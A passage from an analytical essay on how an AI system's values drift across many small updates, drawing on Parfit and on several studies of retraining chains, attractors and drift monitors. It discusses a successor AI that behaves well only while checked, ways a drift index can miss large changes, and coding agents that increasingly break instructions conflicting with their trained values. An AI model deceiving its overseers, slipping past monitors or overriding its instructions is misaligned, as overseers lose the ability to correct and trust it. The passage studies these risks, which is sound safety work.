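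The program also forced some changes. In each round, every farm had a 25 percent chance that one of up to ten possible principles would be rewritten from scratch. If all ten places were equally likely to be chosen, the sharing rule had a 2.5 percent chance of replacement per round, and only about 8 percent of unbroken lines of farms would keep it for 100 rounds. A run without competition or forced changes would show how much of the decline came from the model's own revisions.

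## What small steps do and do not guarantee about values

Whether a system has kept its values depends on which of two criteria we use. *Continuity* requires every step to be small, while *overall similarity* requires the end of the chain to be close to the start. A chain can be continuous and still end far from where it began. For example, someone who compared each simulated farm's list of principles only with the previous version might have found few changes to worry about, even as the commitment to sharing beer faded.

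The distinction comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked what makes someone the same person over time. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) uses *connectedness* for direct links between a person at two times, such as a memory or a lasting desire, and *continuity* for an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman may have thousands of direct links from one day to the next, but few to herself twenty years ago. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, like amoebae. An unbroken chain joins the first, Eve, to the fiftieth, Quinquagesima, yet Quinquagesima may have none of the memories, aims or traits that set Eve apart. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) gives the plainer example of birds, which are related to us through a long chain of ancestors, but not closely.

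Parfit rejects the view that only continuity matters. People could stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity, and most would regret it. Overall similarity is a looser test than connectedness because it ignores how the resemblance came about. However, a developer can measure it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reassuring argument about gradual change goes like this:

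1. No update changes the system's values by more than a small amount.
2. A change that small preserves the values.
3. If every update preserves the values, the whole series preserves them.
4. Therefore the system ends with the values it started with.

The argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "preserves". If it means "leaves exactly the same", premise 3 is true but premise 2 is false. If it means "leaves nearly the same", premise 2 is true but premise 3 is false, because A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are further apart. If it means "connects by a small step", both premises are true, but the conclusion is only that a chain of small steps connects the end to the start, which is the continuity already assumed in premise 1.

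Premise 1 may also be false without anyone noticing. A change can look small because the tests miss it. For example, the retrained models mentioned owls only under their usual system prompt, so tests without that prompt would miss the change. Some steps can also be large even when the average is small. In the document-editing chains, most of the damage came from a few sudden losses.

Even when premise 1 is true, it can offer little reassurance. In the Qwen3 model that came to comply with nearly all harmful requests, the average update changed the outcome for only two or three of the 440 test requests.

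### How far small steps can lead

Suppose no update moves a value score by more than 0.02, and a developer would accept a total change of 0.3. The table applies the earlier patterns to this case without noise, except in the random walk, where each step is 0.02 up or down with equal probability.

| Pattern | Distance after 100 updates | After 1,000 updates | Within 0.3 after 100 updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
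| Directed drift | up to 2.0 | up to 20 | no, if the steps are full-sized |
| Random walk | typically 0.2 | typically 0.6 | in about 87 percent of chains |
| Attraction, s = 0.9 | at most 0.2 | at most 0.2 | yes |
| Attraction, s = 0.98 | up to 0.87 | up to 1.0 | not necessarily |
| Idempotent update | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | yes |

All five rows satisfy continuity. The limits for attraction follow from the fact that each step is s times the one before, so the total distance is

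first step × (1 + s + s² + …) = first step / (1 − s)

A first step of 0.02 allows a total change of 0.2 when s = 0.9 and 1.0 when s = 0.98. The weaker attractor allows five times as much change as the stronger one, even though both begin with the same seemingly harmless step.

A limit on step size can guarantee that a model stays similar to the original only if the developer also limits the number of updates. To guarantee that the model stays within 0.3 of the original over 100 updates, even if every step moves in the same direction, the developer must limit each step to 0.003. If the number of updates is unlimited, no fixed step limit above zero is enough.

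Step checks also detect self-reinforcing traits late. If a deviation starts at 0.01 and grows by 5 percent per update, each step stays below a limit of 0.02 for about 75 updates. By the time a step exceeds that limit, the system is already about 0.4 from its starting point.

When a system changes in many ways at once, the directions of the steps matter as well as their sizes. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the steps, the squared distance from the start is

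|v₁ + v₂ + …|² = Σ |vᵢ|² + 2 Σ vᵢ·vⱼ

where the last sum covers every pair of different steps. Steps in the same direction make it positive, and the distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the steps are at right angles, it is zero and the distance grows as the square root. Steps that undo one another make it negative.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) measured this in a language model with 125 billion weights and a separate lookup table for short word sequences. The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. After each language, Wu recorded the model's internal activations on the same mathematics problems, which no training round had used. The percentages are the change in these activations relative to their original size.

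| What the training changed | Drift if the seven steps were at right angles | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lookup table | 69 percent | 26 percent |
| One set of add-on weights, trained throughout | 130 percent | 97 percent |
| New add-on weights for each language, merged into the model | 101 percent | 64 percent |

In all three cases, later steps partly undid earlier ones. With the lookup table, drift reached 25 percent after the first language and hardly grew afterwards. Wu ran each method only once and measured activations rather than values, but the experiment shows that equally long series of updates can add up to very different amounts of drift in the same model.

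### Corrections along the way

Some plans for advanced AI rely on a chain of small steps. In the online discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, a post about handing safety research over to AI systems, the post's author describes such a chain. An AI that imitates three months of a researcher's work builds one that imitates six months, which builds one that imitates a year, and so on up to many decades. Each system has to vouch only for a successor slightly more capable than itself.

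Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years, so the number of handovers is not the main worry. If each handover changed the values by at most 0.02, the total change could not exceed 0.14. The weak point is premise 1. A successor might behave well only while its predecessor is checking it, so that the measured change is small even though the real change is large. The author agrees that detecting such deception is the main problem for people to solve. A commenter separately objects that safe parts don't always combine into a safe whole.

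The author responds to the worry that errors compound by arguing that faithful successors would look for errors and fix them, as a ball in a bowl rolls back after a push. This analogy works only if the standard for what counts as an error stays fixed. If each system judges its successor by its own slightly altered values, the standard shifts too, and corrections no longer bring later systems back to the original values.

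Whether a developer checks each version against its predecessor or against the original can matter more than how strict the checks are. Suppose every update adds an error of 0.02 in the same direction. One developer compares each version with its predecessor and removes 90 percent of the new error. Another ignores the new error but removes 10 percent of the distance from the original that had built up before the update. After 100 updates, both systems are about 0.2 from the original. After 1,000, the first is 2.0 away, while the second is still about 0.2 away.

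### Would an attractor keep values safe?

An attractor limits how a system's values change, and it makes their endpoint predictable if it is the only attractor or the developer knows which basin of attraction the system is in. But the endpoint may be far from the starting values, and it may be bad, so having an attractor does not guarantee that the system is safe.

For a developer who has trained a model to have unusual values, a strong attractor away from those values is worse than a random walk. A random walk leaves the average where it was, while the attractor causes every chain to lose the trained values. Gemini's rewrites of the sweetener texts lost their original level of certainty in a similar way.

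*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) distinguishes between how far training shifts a model's values, how tightly the model's answers cluster around the new values, and how close those values are to human ones. Training on instructions reliably increased the shift and the clustering, but did not guarantee closeness to human values. In Qwen models, the shift went almost straight towards the human reference point, but the paper found that the direction depended on the training recipe.

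A defender of attractors can reply that earlier training may have already brought a system's values to their attractor. Further updates would then keep them there and correct small disturbances, so the system would satisfy both continuity and overall similarity.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that living things actively counteract disturbances because evolution gave them a drive to maintain themselves, and that language models have no such drive. This is a reason to doubt that models would reverse small changes, but it doesn't settle the matter. A ball in a bowl rolls back after a push without any drive, and a model's weights can likewise pull a text back to a certain style.

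A model that is stable under one procedure may change under another, as Liu and Han's eight models did as soon as they began training on their pooled output. A model with a recently implanted trait is especially unlikely to be stable, because restarting from the original model tends to pull it back.

Even a system that starts at its attractor can leave the basin if the disturbances keep pushing it in the same direction. With s = 0.98 and a push of 0.02 at every update, it ends up 1.0 away from the attractor. If the edge of the basin is 0.5 away, the system crosses it after about 35 updates and may then head somewhere else. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) therefore requires a model to stay within its safe basin throughout training, not just at the end. The paper measures the basin's width by altering the weights and recording how often attacks on the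 model succeed. To limit drift, it filters out the training examples that cause the most.

A developer can test the reply as with a text, by altering the model's values deliberately and checking whether they return.

### From the experiments to values

Much of the clearest evidence about long chains concerns properties of text, such as certainty or the number of function words. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which lead someone to consistently choose one kind of option over another. A text can become calmer or vaguer without any change in what the model would choose. The patterns may carry over to values, because the same mathematics applies to any quantity that one generation passes to the next. But the specific numbers don't carry over, so the s for honesty can't be inferred from an s of 0.98 for certainty.

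A large internal change does not always do harm. In Wu's experiment, the method that most changed the model's activations on mathematics problems also made it better at predicting the correct solutions.

Conduct can also drift while the written principles stay the same. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave programming agents instructions that conflicted with other values. The agents seemed to value security and privacy strongly. They readily broke instructions that opposed these values but were more reluctant to violate the values themselves. Violations tended to increase over time, especially under pressure. The study covers three models and three pairs of values in small programs, and one of the models, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted little in most of the tests. If the pattern is general, conduct drifts toward trained-in values, and instructions that oppose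 those values have less effect as the work continues. This would be useful when the trained-in values are good and the instruction is bad, but harmful in the opposite case.

Most of the retraining chains lasted between three and twenty generations, whereas a deployed system might go through hundreds of updates. A trait that gained 14 points in twenty rounds would fall just short of Roe and colleagues' threshold for amplification, but at that rate it would gain 70 points in a hundred rounds. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents with long-term memory can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions with no detectable anomaly in any one. It cites a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged markedly after about 1,000 interactions. The simulation assumes a kind of random walk, so it can't show that real agents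 follow one, and the survey treats the figure as an order of magnitude. A test of ten interactions would show only a tenth of the spread reached after 1,000 if that assumption is right, and only a hundredth of the change if the drift is steady and in one direction.

The size of the models matters too, but its effect is hard to predict. Most of the retraining experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion weights, far smaller than the strongest commercial ones. Newer and stronger models did less damage to documents they edited repeatedly. Yet in the experiments with harmless cues, compliance with harmful requests rose most in the largest Qwen3 model tested. More capable models may make fewer accidental errors but shift further in whatever direction their training pushes them.

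Most of the experiments were closed loops, whereas companies correct their models from outside. Regular correction towards a fixed standard limits total drift, as fresh real data does in a retraining chain. However, *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that laws, social norms and known failures change, so the target of training does too. It proposes a training objective that rewards agreement with current preferences and penalises distance from earlier approved versions of the model. This penalty limits total drift if those versions include the first approved one, but if they are mainly recent, it limits little more than the size of each step.

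### When change is an improvement

Overall similarity to the original values is a poor ideal if those values were flawed or incomplete. Parfit gives the example of someone who loses five unwanted features under hypnosis, among them laziness and a fear of flying. The person is less connected to their earlier self but better off. Parfit holds that the value of such a change depends on what the person loses and gains, as well as on how much.

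*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that any fixed description of values will eventually fit badly, partly because AI systems change the world those values apply to. For example, developers might train a system to value transparency, defined as explaining its reasoning clearly. The word becomes ambiguous once systems can give clear, convincing explanations that are false. A system that kept the old definition exactly would pass the similarity test without serving the purpose of transparency.

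The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, but only to those that revise their values through moral reflection. Locking in present-day people's moral beliefs would, on this view, preserve their mistakes. The systems should first show stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which the blogger says current models lack. Preferences that drift at random or because of a repeated cue would fail that condition, however small each step.

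It is difficult to tell a good reason for a change in values from a bad one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses the same problem in people, whose answers to moral questions can change over time. It suggests that an AI should follow changes that reflect careful thought about all the information, and may ignore changes that happened because someone stopped considering part of it. Both kinds of change could produce the same new answer, so a developer has to know how the change happened.

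*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes accepting a new value only if it is a demonstrable improvement on an old one. The new value might correct an error or omission, or resolve a conflict between values. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when honesty should come first and when tact should. This rule requires a reason for each step, which a limit on step size does not.

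But approving each step separately can fail in much the same way as the small-steps argument. Gemini gave a reason for each new persona in its happiness prompts, yet the series went in a loop. If a system judges its own changes, its standards can change along with its values. It would help to show the original version the whole change, with all the reasons, and ask whether it accepts the result. Independent people should judge the change too, since the original may be flawed and a persuasive argument may be wrong.

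### Monitoring drift in practice

Distance from the original can show that there is a change to evaluate, but not whether the change is good. It is also easier to detect than a difference between consecutive versions. If a score drifts steadily over fifty updates, detecting the change between two consecutive versions takes 2,500 times as many equally noisy ratings as detecting the total change.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitoring system that makes this comparison. Qwen3 8B answered a task, a program evaluated the answer and wrote a prompt asking for a better one, and the model tried again, for up to 20 cycles. They ran this on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. The paper refers to successive models but does not describe training the weights, so the loop resembles a transmission chain with feedback.

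In each cycle, the system compares the new answer with the first one and calculates a "Goal Drift Index":

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning component is the embedding distance between the two answers, the distribution component is the change in the spread of recent answers' embeddings, and the structure component covers length and formatting. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 using human judgements on a small set of calibration tasks. The system stops a run if the index exceeds the threshold, if the answer breaks all its explicit rules, or if quality seems likely to fall back.

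The index rose at first and levelled off within about five cycles, with averages between 0.32 and 0.35. Quality scores rose by 18 percent in programming, 17 percent in mathematics and only 4 percent in truthfulness. All 170 rule violations occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and more than half were fabrications.

Sahoo and colleagues did not measure a baseline without safeguards, so these results can't show that the safeguards reduced drift. They say only that a system without safeguards "would likely" drift more. The averages are also low partly because the stopping rule ends a run once its index passes 0.44.

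A weighted average can also hide a large change of one kind. If the meaning score reached its maximum of 1 and the other three stayed at zero, the index would be 0.38, too low to trigger the alarm. A separate threshold for each measure would catch this. The index also counts every change as drift, even the correction of a wrong answer. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first version was already misaligned, the index only measures distance from a bad starting point.

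The paper's theoretical appendix overstates how well small steps limit drift. It bounds total drift by the sum of the sizes of all the changes in quality, then concludes that drift grows only as the square root of the number of cycles when those changes average zero. But sizes are never negative, so they can't cancel, and their sum grows in proportion to the number of cycles. Showing a slower rate would require evidence about the directions of the changes.

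Measured drift also depends on the baseline. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in a simulated society. By the stricter of two measures, only 1.9 percent of GPT-4o's characters drifted, as did 6.4 percent of those played by a small Gemma model. Yet comparing the characters with their assigned profiles showed that the population had a different mix of values and that many moderate characters had become more traditional. The drift measure compared each character's whole history with its first two conversations, so it could not detect a change that had happened by then.

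A system that learns something important later needs a second baseline. Wu found that the loss of a learned language followed how far the model had drifted since learning it, not how far it had drifted from the original model on unrelated problems. The lookup table changed the activations on mathematics problems least, but it changed those for the learned languages about as much as the shared add-on weights did. If a developer adds a safety rule at update 40, they should compare later versions with version 40 on that rule and with the original on everything else.

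Running several chains helps show whether a change is typical. If one chain in ten goes badly wrong, a developer who runs five chains has a 59 percent chance of seeing no bad ones, and a developer who runs twenty has a 12 percent chance. Because bad chains can be rare, developers should look at the worst chains as well as the average.

Unlike monitoring, an anchor limits the drift itself, but it also resists good changes. Even a weak anchor would gradually undo most of an approved improvement, so developers who want to keep the improvement have to move the anchor. That makes the change an explicit decision that people can examine before accepting it.
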